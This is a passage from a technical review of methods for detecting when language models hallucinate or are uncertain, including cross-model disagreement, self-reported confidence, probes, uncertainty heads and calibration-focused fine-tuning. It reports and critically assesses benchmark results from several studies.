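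The first and last columns both show results for unanswerable questions about passages, but accuracy is over 92% when fine-tuning included such questions and at most 63% when it didn't. A model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" may divide its probability between that reply and an invented answer, which makes its first token uncertain. If it was fine-tuned only on answerable questions, it may give less probability to abstaining. On the out-of-distribution test, the ensembles were hardly better than four samples from one model, and Arteaga and colleagues conclude that uncertainty methods remain limited on such examples.

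The members of these ensembles all started from the same pretrained network, which may explain why ensembling added so little. Later work has used models from different developers to get more independent answers.

### Disagreement between different models

If different models make different mistakes, a second model can expose an error that the first always repeats (a self-consistent error). Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore gave each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's internal representations, and combined the probe's score with the score from the first model's probe. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

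A method that MIT publicised in March 2026 needs only the models' answers. Its primary paper, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, by Kimia Hamidieh and colleagues, measures the similarity of two answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. It then computes three quantities:

aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among the target model's own answers

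total = 1 − average similarity between the target's answers and the ensemble's answers

epistemic = total − aleatoric

If the target gives the same false answer every time, and that answer's average similarity to the ensemble's answers is 0.4, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the total and epistemic uncertainties are both 0.6. The split resembles the entropy formula, but the epistemic part can be negative, which can't happen with entropies. It is negative when the target's answers are less similar to each other than to the ensemble's answers.

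The models in the ensemble should be plausible alternatives to the target model but not near copies of it. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that the team tried more complex ways of choosing such models, but taking them from different companies worked best. Adding random noise to one model's weights gave smaller gains.

The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on ten tasks. The researchers compared ten answers from the target model with two answers from each of the five models, so that both sides had the same number of answers. A larger Llama model judged which answers were right. The table gives AUROCs for six of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

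| Task | Target's own answers (aleatoric) | Epistemic alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

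The total is the best of the three scores on each of these tasks, but the evidence for some of the gains is weak. Each task had 100 prompts, and the models got over 90% of the CoQA questions and translations right. Qwen made only about three errors on CoQA, far too few for a reliable AUROC. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because each model made roughly 30 to 40 errors. Across all models and tasks combined, the AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746.

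Among the 5% of answers on which the target model was most consistent, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. This is more direct evidence that the method addresses the blind spot. The difference shrank as the target's answers became more varied, so a second model is most useful when the first model's answers are consistent.

For Mistral, the total averaged 0.718 over eight question-answering and mathematics tasks, compared with 0.603 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.584 for semantic entropy. However, SelfCheckGPT did much better on GSM8K, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.61 for the total. Adding weaker models can also make the results worse. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and adding the others lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626, probably because they often gave different answers when Llama was right.

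The gains also varied across the three BIG-Bench Hard tasks that the researchers rewrote. The total beat the target's own consistency for all five models on Disambiguation QA, three on Word Sorting, and two on Boolean Expressions.

Disagreement works best as a sign of uncertainty when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, and the method would count that as uncertainty. The method also fails when models share an error. In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, each pair got 12 to 15 questions wrong together and chose the same wrong option on 50 to 71% of them. The rate expected by chance was 27 to 38%, given how often each model chose each wrong option. The excess was not statistically clear for Opus 4.7.

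This doesn't contradict the 9.6% Tan and colleagues found. They counted all of the first model's repeated errors, including on questions the second model got right, while Ding counted only questions both models got wrong. GPQA also has just three wrong options per question, and a few of its listed answers may be wrong. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and on a subject this text covers poorly, their agreement may be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

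### The cost in extra model calls

A call here means generating one complete answer. The counts below exclude the answer the user sees and are for typical settings in these studies.

| Method | Extra answers | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 to 15 | Entailment checks between answers |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 10 | One check per sentence per sample |
| Ensemble of four versions | About 3 | Training and storing the versions |
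| Bayesian router | 0 | Fine-tuning, and about 1% more computation |
| Second model with a probe | 0 | The second model reads the answer; labelled training data |
| Five different models, two answers each | 9 or 10 | Running five models |

Comparing answers can require many checks. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so testing entailment in both directions takes up to 90 checks. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group takes fewer. SelfCheckGPT needs 60 checks for a six-sentence answer and ten samples.

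Storage is the main problem for ordinary ensembles. An ensemble of four models stores four copies of each weight matrix, which is about 67 million numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. BatchEnsemble stores one copy, about 17 million numbers, plus about 33,000 more in total for the four members.

Hamidieh and colleagues timed their method on TriviaQA. Generating ten answers per question from a single model took 244 seconds in total on one graphics processor. Generating two answers per question from each of five models took 392 seconds, mostly because the processor had to load each model in turn. Using five processors in parallel reduced this to about 78 seconds. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, one answer from each of the five models gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, while 20 answers from the target model alone gave 0.71 to 0.84. Generating more answers from the same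 model takes more time and can't reveal an error that the model always repeats.

Systems can also stop sampling early when the first answers agree. In Ding's data, this cut the average from 50 samples to about 20 without raising the error rate of the majority answer. Stopping early saves money on easy questions, but the system also draws the fewest samples when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

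## Asking or training a model to predict its own errors

An engineer can use a single answer, or the prompt alone, to estimate whether the model will be right. This takes less compute than generating several answers and comparing them. The engineer can ask the model for the estimate or train a predictor on examples of the model's past right and wrong answers. A trained predictor usually gives better estimates on questions similar to its training examples, but it may have learned cues that don't apply to a new task.

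### Asking the model

The simplest form of self-report is to have the model state its confidence as a number, such as "90%", along with its answer. The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the probability that the softmax gave the answer. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this internal confidence from the certainty a model expresses in words, and observes that most calibration methods deal only with the internal kind. Users who can't see a model's probabilities have to rely on its words.

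Stated confidence was a weak signal in the comparisons by Li, Qiang and colleagues and by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. This may be partly because the numbers are coarse. If a model writes "90%" after most of its answers, those answers tie, and ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

P(True) scores an answer by a token probability instead of a number the model writes. A second prompt shows the model the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" as the next token. Different wordings of the same answer no longer split the probability, because the second prompt asks whether the claim is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that the method worked better when the model also saw several of its other sampled answers.

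A model that has learned a falsehood will tend to judge it true, so P(True), like repeated sampling, did worse on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. The extra prompt doesn't always help. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.652 for P(True) and 0.655 for perplexity with Qwen2.5-14B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Self-evaluation can also fail under a modest shift, as it did when Terven and colleagues moved their filter from TriviaQA to NQ-Open.

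### Estimating before the answer

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question, made before it writes anything. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce this estimate, using the models' own graded answers. The estimates were good on questions like those used in training and partly carried over to other tasks, but they were poorly calibrated on new tasks. Of the questions given an estimate of 80% on a new task, the model might answer many more or fewer than 80% correctly, even if it still did better on questions with higher estimates.

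Researchers now often use a much smaller predictor for the same purpose. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state (the vector inside the network) at the prompt's last token. The regression's AUROC for predicting errors, averaged over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, was 0.771 on TriviaQA and 0.679 on MMLU questions rewritten without answer options. On MMLU it did slightly better than semantic entropy (0.663), which requires sampling many answers.

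Those figures come from training and testing on the same dataset, so they don't show whether the 2022 problem remains. PredictaBoard's assessors make the same kind of prediction from the text of the question. They were tested on new tasks, and their calibration got worse on BBH.

### Query-level uncertainty

Chen and colleagues get an estimate like P(IK) without any training. Their prompt contains the question and an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether the model can answer it accurately. The model processes this prompt once and generates nothing. The last layer's logits for the two words at the final token give

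P(Yes) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

The same calculation works on earlier layers, because their vectors have the same length and fit the same output weights. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the most useful P(Yes) came from an earlier layer, not the last one. Finding the best position for each model would require labelled questions, so Chen and colleagues average P(Yes) over all layers and the last few tokens, giving most weight to the last layer and last token. At a distance of d layers or tokens from the end, the weight is

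w(d) = exp(−d²) / Σ exp(−d²)

This gives a weight of about 0.72 to the last layer, 0.27 to the second-to-last and 0.01 to the third-to-last, with the same weights for tokens. Multiplying the layer and token weights shows that about 97% of the score comes from the last two layers at the last two tokens. Chen and colleagues call the weighted average Internal Confidence.

They tested it on TriviaQA, the science questions in SciQ, and GSM8K. A question counted as answerable if the model answered it correctly when always choosing the most probable token. The table gives AUROCs for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, averaged over the three datasets.

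| Signal | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the question | 0.577 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| P(Yes), last layer and token | 0.598 | 0.555 | 0.609 |
| P(Yes), plain average | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.635 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.598 | 0.642 | 0.671 |

Internal Confidence had the best average for the two larger models and tied with the simplest P(Yes) for the smallest. On GSM8K, the smallest model's score was close to guessing, at 0.539. For Phi-3, Internal Confidence had an average calibration error of 0.127, compared with 0.075 for the simplest P(Yes), so the paper's figures don't support its claim that Internal Confidence is consistently better calibrated.

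The main advantage is speed. The next table compares it with signals that require a written answer, using Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K.

| Signal | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.668 | 0.3 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.685 | 25.1 |
| SAR (weights tokens by relevance) | 0.657 | 180.6 |
| Perplexity | 0.655 | 9.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.600 | 151.8 |

Internal Confidence is 32 times faster than perplexity and about 600 times faster than SAR. Sequence probability had a higher AUROC, although the paper's discussion describes Internal Confidence's as the best. The paper also lists as a limitation that the method still performs worse than signals computed from answers.

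Most of the time listed for perplexity presumably goes into generating the answer. A system that will show the user an answer anyway can compute perplexity in almost no extra time, so Internal Confidence saves time mainly when its score decides what the system does next. Chen and colleagues tested two such uses on TriviaQA. In one, Phi-3 received search results only when its score was low. In the other, it passed low-scoring questions to Llama. In both, some thresholds reduced the number of searches or calls to Llama without lowering accuracy, but finding such a threshold in advance would require labelled questions.

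Because the method has no training data, it can't overfit to one subject. The study doesn't test whether a threshold chosen on one kind of question works on another.

### Semantic Self-Distillation

A model's sampled answers spread widely when it is unsure, but measuring the spread takes many samples. Semantic Self-Distillation trains a small network to predict the spread from the prompt. For each of 4,000 training prompts, Phillips and colleagues sampled 32 answers, used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and compressed each vector to 16 numbers. The network takes the hidden state at the prompt's last token and outputs a probability distribution q over answer vectors. q combines up to ten overlapping bell curves. Training makes q assign high probability to the vectors of the sampled answers.

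For a new prompt, the score is the Rényi entropy of the predicted distribution:

−log ∫ q(z)² dz

The integral is low when q is concentrated around one meaning and high when q is spread out. It has an exact formula for bell curves, so the system needs neither samples nor grades for the answers.

The table gives AUROCs for predicting wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, with each trained method tested on the dataset it learned from.

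| Method | Samples answers for each new prompt | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the answer vectors | Yes | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | No | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | No | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | No | 0.708 | 0.623 |

On TriviaQA, Semantic Self-Distillation slightly outperforms the sampled spread it imitates, but compressing each answer to 16 numbers puts the sampled version at a disadvantage. With 128 numbers per answer, the sampled spread reached 0.757 and the distilled version 0.703. Both simple probes did better than Semantic Self-Distillation on the two datasets, so an engineer who only wants to predict errors has little reason to choose the more complex method.

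When the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the sampled spread is zero, but the small network may still predict a wide spread if the prompt resembles others that produced varied answers. Phillips and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the network sometimes beats direct sampling.

They also tested three of the models on the dataset that the small network had not been trained on.

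| Model | TriviaQA, trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA, trained on MMLU | MMLU, trained on MMLU | MMLU, trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.595 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.737 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.574 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.748 | 0.717 | 0.635 | 0.595 |

The average drop is 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on MMLU, which Phillips and colleagues call limited. But the MMLU scores were not far above 0.5 before the drop. If the predictor's skill is measured as its score above 0.5, the drop removes about 19% of that skill on TriviaQA and 37% on MMLU.

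The predicted distribution can also score a finished answer by how probable it makes that answer's vector. When Phillips and colleagues paired prompts with answers taken from other prompts, this score picked out the mismatched answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99 on TriviaQA. The AUROCs were only 0.56 to 0.62 for separating the model's own wrong answers from its right ones. When a question asks for a date, for example, a wrong date looks much like the expected kind of answer. A system could use the score to catch an answer that belongs to another question, but not most hallucinations.

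### Probes and uncertainty heads

A probe can also read hidden states while the model writes an answer or afterward. The probe is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of error. An uncertainty head is a larger network attached to the model for the same purpose, and neither it nor the probe changes the model's answers.

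*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that estimates whether individual claims in a long answer are false. Its main input is attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For every token, the head receives the attention paid to the few tokens just before it, from all parts of the network, and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The head uses a small transformer to combine this information across the answer, then averages the result over the tokens in each claim to make its estimate. It has about 10 million parameters and adds about 5% to the running time.

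To get training data, the researchers had Mistral 7B write biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o then divided the biographies into claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to judge. Labelling 3,300 biographies cost about $100. The researchers trained the head on these biographies and tested it on eight subjects, with 100 prompts each. The table gives the AUPR for detecting unsupported claims. CCP (Claim Conditioned Probability) is a score based on token probabilities that needs no training.

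| Subject | Guessing | CCP | Hidden-state classifier | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (used in training) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
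| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The head's AUPR falls from 0.66 to between 0.34 and 0.56 on new subjects, but these figures exaggerate the loss. Unsupported claims were rarer in every other subject than in biographies, which lowers the AUPR of any detector. A rough correction is to express each score as a share of the distance from guessing to perfect:

(AUPR − guessing) / (1 − guessing)

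By this measure, the head scores 0.52 on biographies and 0.25 to 0.41 on the other subjects, with an average of 0.35. CCP also falls, from 0.30 to an average of 0.15, even though it wasn't trained on any subject. So part of the head's drop is probably because errors in the other subjects are harder to detect. The study doesn't include a head trained on each test subject, which would be needed to measure how large that part is. Adding all the subjects except the test one to the training data raised the AUPR by at most 0.02.

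Attention seems to transfer better than hidden states, which Shelmanov and colleagues say contain a lot of information about the subject. The hidden-state classifier lost its advantage over CCP on movies and inventions. When the researchers varied the inputs to their own head, the versions that used hidden states began to overfit within one to three passes through the training data, while the attention version could train for ten without overfitting.

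A change of language seems to matter less than a change of subject. After the same correction, a head trained on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B scored 0.38 on English biographies, 0.36 on Russian, 0.40 on Chinese and 0.34 on German. All of these tests involve fairly mild shifts, since every prompt asks for a factual text about something well known. They don't show how well the head would work on reasoning problems such as those in BBH.

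A cross-layer probe called CLAP lost far more of its accuracy. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. CLAP reads the hidden states of every layer at the end of an answer and compresses each layer's state to 128 numbers. A small transformer then learns which layers to rely on. The researchers trained CLAP on TriviaQA or on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of Google search questions, and tested it on questions about cities and their countries. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 7B for CLAP and two simpler probes that also use all the layers.

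| Probe | TriviaQA | NQ | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on cities | Trained on NQ, tested on cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value across layers | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| All layers joined together (256 numbers each) | 0.826 | 0.869 | 0.568 | 0.544 |
| CLAP | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.574 | 0.558 |

A score of 0.574 is only slightly better than guessing, though Suresh and colleagues conclude that CLAP remains highly reliable out of distribution. In their broader comparison, over twenty pairs of training and test sets, they report only CLAP's performance relative to other probes. Depending on the language model, CLAP ranged from 1.6% worse to 3.6% better than the single-layer probe that did best on the training subject.

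The drop is surprising because city questions are short and factual, much like those in TriviaQA, and the *DUD* probe lost very little in a similar transfer. One possible explanation is that a probe can score well on a varied dataset by recognising which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong. City questions are all of one kind, so the probe would have to recognise which individual facts the model lacks.

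### Uncertainty-calibrated fine-tuning

Developers can fine-tune a model so that its own probabilities better indicate when it may be wrong, without adding a separate detector. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo, 2024) does this with a new loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. The loss depends on whether the model's most probable token at each position in a training answer matches the reference token. It is high when the model is confident and the tokens differ, or when the model is uncertain and they match.

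Let W be the set of positions where the top token is wrong and R the set where it is right. Let pᵢ be the top token's probability and Hᵢ the entropy over all possible tokens at position i. The loss is

L = −(1/|W|) Σ_{i∈W} pᵢ log(tanh Hᵢ) − (1/|R|) Σ_{i∈R} (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − tanh Hᵢ)

The tanh function maps the entropy to a value between 0 and 1. The table shows what a single token would add to the loss before averaging.

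| Top token | Probability | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, confident | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Wrong, uncertain | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Right, confident | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Right, uncertain | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the negative log-probability of the reference token, so it always raises that token's probability. The new loss makes the model less certain when its top token is wrong, but the formula doesn't push it towards the correct token. This did not reduce accuracy in the main experiment. On CoQA's conversational questions, Llama-2-7B answered 92.6% correctly after training with the new loss and 92.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, up from 83.5% before any fine-tuning.

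The researchers used LoRA to train less than 1% of the parameters. The next table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers to CoQA questions. Predictive entropy is calculated from five sampled answers that are not grouped by meaning.

| Signal | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Uncertainty-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.740 |
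| Predictive entropy | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.741 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.747 | 0.689 | 0.774 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new loss raises perplexity's AUROC from 0.632 to 0.740 and semantic entropy's from 0.689 to 0.774. Perplexity's AUROC improves by nearly as much over the original model, but about two thirds of semantic entropy's gain only recovers what ordinary fine-tuning lost, since the original model scored 0.747. Expected calibration error falls from 0.034 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.009. On TriviaQA, the AUROC gains are much smaller, from 0.819 to 0.839 for perplexity and from 0.837 to 0.842 for semantic entropy.

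Some of the benefit carried over to another dataset. When Krishnan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on CoQA and tested it on TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.826 with the new loss and 0.785 with the ordinary one. It had scored 0.822 before fine-tuning, so here too the new loss mostly avoided harm. On longer biographies, perplexity's score rose from 0.579 to 0.612, while semantic entropy stayed close to chance (0.528 and 0.535).

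In a separate test of detecting out-of-domain prompts, the researchers measured how well the uncertainty of the model fine-tuned on CoQA distinguished biomedical questions in the BioASQ dataset from CoQA questions.

| Signal | Ordinary fine-tuning | Uncertainty-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.783 | 0.903 |
| Perplexity | 0.766 | 0.893 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.750 | 0.776 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.906 |

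Three of the four signals improve by more than 0.11. Llama 2's pretraining data almost certainly include biomedical text, so BioASQ is unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data, not outside the model's trained knowledge as the paper describes out-of-domain prompts. Training the model to be confident on CoQA could widen the gap between the datasets without making the model any better at detecting what medical knowledge it lacks.

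These AUROCs also don't measure whether the flagged biomedical answers were wrong. They are higher than the AUROCs for detecting errors on CoQA, but the two tests use different questions, so the method may not be generally better at finding unfamiliar prompts than at finding errors.

### When the detector is out of distribution

A prompt can be out-of-distribution for a trained detector because it differs from the examples used to fit the detector, even if the language model handles such prompts well. The detector's scores may still look normal, just as a language model's answer to a strange question may be fluent.

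Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a geometric explanation for such failures. They gave three models factual and hallucinated versions of text from three datasets and compared the average hidden states of the two groups. Most of the useful signal lay along a single direction in the space of hidden states, the difference between the two averages. A logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.952 within a dataset, but removing this direction reduced detection to chance (0.499).

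The directions for different datasets were orthogonal, or at right angles. Suppose factual and hallucinated texts differ along the horizontal axis in one dataset and along the vertical axis in another. A probe that measures only horizontal position separates the two groups well in the first dataset but gives them the same average score in the second. Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. Their experiments used prepared pairs of texts, and they acknowledge that detectors applied to freely generated answers have sometimes transferred better.

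Adding a second detector to check whether a prompt resembles the first one's training data only partly solves the problem, because the second detector also needs a reference distribution and a threshold, and the first may still be right about an unfamiliar prompt. Saeed and colleagues gained little from a similar check based on distance.

The engineer can check the detector more directly by grading some of the model's answers on the new task. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.82 is about 0.05, so this sample would be enough to detect a drop as large as CLAP's. The engineer could then retrain the detector or stop using it for that task. This check requires examples of the task before the engineer relies on the detector, so it can't be done for a task nobody anticipated.

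## Which signals catch hallucinated answers on unfamiliar tasks

Most papers compare a new signal with a few older ones, using their own models, questions and grading, so comparing scores across papers doesn't reveal much about which family of signals works best. A few studies have tested several families on the same answers, and in these the best signal depends more on the kind of error the model makes and how the researchers grade the answers than on whether the task is unfamiliar.

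### Twelve methods on three question sets

Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested twelve uncertainty methods on answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. They treated two question sets as familiar: CoQA, which asks about a story, and bAbI, which asks about short texts describing people moving between rooms. The unfamiliar set was ALCUNA, which asks about invented entities built from the attributes of real ones, so the invented entities can't have been in the training data.

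The researchers scored each method by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which compares the method's accuracy-rejection curve with those of perfect and random rejection. A PRR of 1 means the method rejects the worst answers first, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to reject the better answers. The researchers graded the answers in five ways. One used the language model Gemma, and another used student raters, who graded 600 answers from each of CoQA and ALCUNA. The table gives the PRR for six of the methods.

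| Method | CoQA, Gemma | CoQA, people | bAbI, Gemma | bAbI, people | ALCUNA, Gemma | ALCUNA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.419 | 0.168 | 0.092 | 0.424 | −0.131 | 0.711 |
| Perplexity | 0.381 | 0.159 | 0.320 | 0.468 | −0.103 | 0.658 |
| Sequence probability | 0.280 | 0.155 | 0.418 | 0.575 | −0.368 | 0.512 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.285 | 0.180 | 0.305 | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.647 |
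| Mahalanobis distance | −0.139 | −0.012 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.414 | 0.334 |
| P(True) | 0.136 | −0.026 | 0.024 | −0.375 | −0.032 | 0.334 |

Wang and colleagues rely mainly on Gemma's grades. Softmax signals do best on both familiar datasets by those grades, and Mahalanobis distance does best on ALCUNA, 0.10 ahead of the next method. They conclude that token probabilities suit familiar questions, while distances and P(True) do better on unfamiliar ones.

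The human ratings don't support this. On ALCUNA, mean token entropy ranks first by those ratings, while Mahalanobis distance and P(True) tie for tenth out of twelve. P(True) isn't among the top methods by Gemma's grades either. The paper gives no error bars, and with 600 ratings, the gaps of about 0.05 between the top methods could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 0.38 between mean token entropy and Mahalanobis distance is probably real.

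The ranking of the twelve methods changes more with the grader than with the dataset. On ALCUNA, the rank correlation between the methods' scores under Gemma and under human raters is about −0.4. With human ratings throughout, the correlation is about 0.7 between CoQA and ALCUNA, but only about 0.2 between CoQA and bAbI, the two familiar datasets. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity determines which method works.

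"I don't know" replies may explain part of the conflict. The prompt for ALCUNA invited them, and the study counts them as top-quality answers. A judging model that compares such a reply with the reference answer may mark it wrong. High softmax confidence in "I don't know" would then go with good answers when people grade them, but with wrong answers when Gemma does.

### Following instructions

A model can also fail without stating anything false, for example by leaving out a word that the user asked for. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied such failures in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, beginning with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a simple program can check. The softmax and self-report signals had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.61 on the natural responses of four models with up to 13 billion parameters.

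Uncertainty signals are hard to evaluate on natural responses because factors other than correctness affect the scores. Wrong responses tended to be longer, which makes sequence probability look better at detecting errors because longer responses generally get lower probabilities. Stated confidence also reflected how well the response was written. Llama 2 7B gave an average confidence of 7.4 out of 9 to well-written responses that broke the instruction and 7.0 to poorly written ones that followed it.

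Heo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write three kinds of response, all of similar length: some followed the instruction, some broke it completely and some broke it slightly. For example, one instruction was to write a résumé containing the words "friends" and "Hanson", and the slightly wrong response contained only one of them. A third test used natural responses from several models, filtered for quality. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

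| Signal | Complete failures | Slight failures | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal representations | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| P(True), normalised | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Sequence probability | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The probe is best at detecting complete failures, but every signal performs close to chance on slight failures. Sequence probability does well only on natural responses, where length still predicts whether a response is a failure.

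The probe did best, but unlike the other signals, it was trained on labelled responses to similar prompts. The comparison is also unusual because all four models scored the same set of responses, most of which they hadn't written, so the test is closer to checking someone else's answers than to checking their own.

A model's ability to follow an instruction is partly separate from its ability to notice a violation. The models obeyed an instruction to avoid punctuation only 10 to 24% of the time, yet their signals were relatively good for detecting these failures. Semantic entropy would be a poor choice for this task, since two responses can both obey an instruction and mean quite different things.

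### Repetition and confidence

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them when sampled again and whether it assigns their tokens a high probability.

| | Answers vary | Answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| **High token confidence** | Drift | Entrenched |
| **Low token confidence** | Confabulation | Knotted |

Comparing repeated answers should catch the errors in the left column, and softmax signals should catch those in the bottom row. Neither catches an entrenched error. Chauhan expects that only a judging model will, preferably one from another company, because a judge trained on similar text may have learned the same falsehood.

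If confidence means sequence probability, a model can't be highly confident in several different answers at once, because no more than one complete answer can have a probability above one half. Drift can still occur with scores that average over many tokens, or with P(True), since a model may assign a high P(True) to each of several answers.

In one of Chauhan's worked examples, two signals catch mostly the same errors. Llama-3-8B got 205 of 500 TriviaQA questions wrong. A check on whether sampled answers contradicted each other flagged 142 of these errors, and P(True) flagged 147. Together they flagged 170, leaving 35 entrenched errors (17%) that neither signal caught. Using both signals, and flagging an answer if either one flags it, raises the share of errors caught from about 70% with one signal to 83%, but it also raises the share of right answers flagged from about 20% to 32%.

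A judge model can catch some wrong answers that a consistency check misses because the answering model repeats them. In one test, GPT-4o judged Llama's answers to PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. Wrong answers that only GPT-4o caught made up about 21% of all errors, and those that only the consistency check caught made up about 8%.

For stronger models the families are harder to tell apart. The table gives the AUROC of the best signal in each family for GPT-4o.

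| Questions | Repeated answers | Token probabilities and P(True) | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| TriviaQA | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
| HaluEval (chosen to provoke hallucinations) | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.579 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable questions) | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.528 |

The confidence intervals mostly extend 0.04 to 0.08 on either side, so the differences within a row could be noise, but the differences between rows are much larger. For GPT-4o, switching families would have improved results far less than asking easier questions.

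Chauhan also tests the scheme with outside labels, predicting, for example, that questions about famous entities fall in the entrenched cell and questions about obscure ones in the confabulation cell. Most of them do, but the counts include right answers. A model is usually consistent and confident about famous entities because it knows them, so this result is little evidence about errors.

### Questions with no answer

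Every family fell to about chance on SelfAware, the dataset in that study that comes closest to testing prompts outside the model's knowledge. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot. If a model invents an answer, repeats it and gives it a high probability, nothing in the output shows that the answer is invented, and a judge may lack the same knowledge.

The argument is sound for errors of that kind, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are. A program graded the replies by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", and only 47 of GPT-4o's 500 replies passed. A reply that explained why experts disagree would count as a fabrication unless it used one of those phrases.

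The evidence that fabrications repeat is also weak for two of the three models. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the consistency score was based on exact matches between samples. It was zero on essentially every question, meaning no two replies had the same wording, but the threshold still placed all of them in the "answer repeats" column. Llama's result used a better score and is more convincing, with 62% of its replies in the entrenched cell and 27% in drift.

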